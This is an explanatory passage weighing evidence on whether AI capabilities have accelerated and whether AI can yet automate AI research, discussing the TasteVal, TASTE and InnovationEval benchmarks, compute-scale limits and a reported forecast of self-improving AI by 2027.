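AI capabilities may also have accelerated for reasons unrelated to AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of four measures are best described by a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times faster than before. The fourth shows no acceleration. Several things changed within the same few months, including much more inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Both use compute, so they could explain the faster trend without AI doing any research.

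The most direct evidence on the experiment bottleneck comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose experiments and interpret the results while a separate coding agent runs them. On eight open-ended problems, it measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best attempt by human experts, with at least two experts trying each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts with 2.3 times less compute and at about a thirtieth of their cost, though the compute advantage could be much smaller (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

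If AI picks experiments twice as well, a fixed stock of chips goes twice as far, which weakens Erdil's objection. But the models' final scores kept doubling only about every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. This slower trend can be consistent with the three-month doubling if scores barely rise with extra compute near the experts' level, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in compute. The three-month doubling could therefore reflect this weak relationship between compute and scores as much as better judgement.

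NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the result helped persuade Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. The article notes that the test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on. That choice is harder to score. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, using experienced researchers' preferences as the reference answers. Human researchers agree with those answers only an estimated 77% of the time, so even a model with excellent judgement might not score much higher.

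Other evidence is just as mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), had already disagreed about how to read such evidence. Some saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

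TasteVal also can't test Erdil's claim about scale, because it limits each attempt to 40 hours of computing on one H100, or about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at peak speed. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about seven million times as much. A model could be excellent at choosing experiments that small and still need a lot of compute to find a method that works only at the larger scale.
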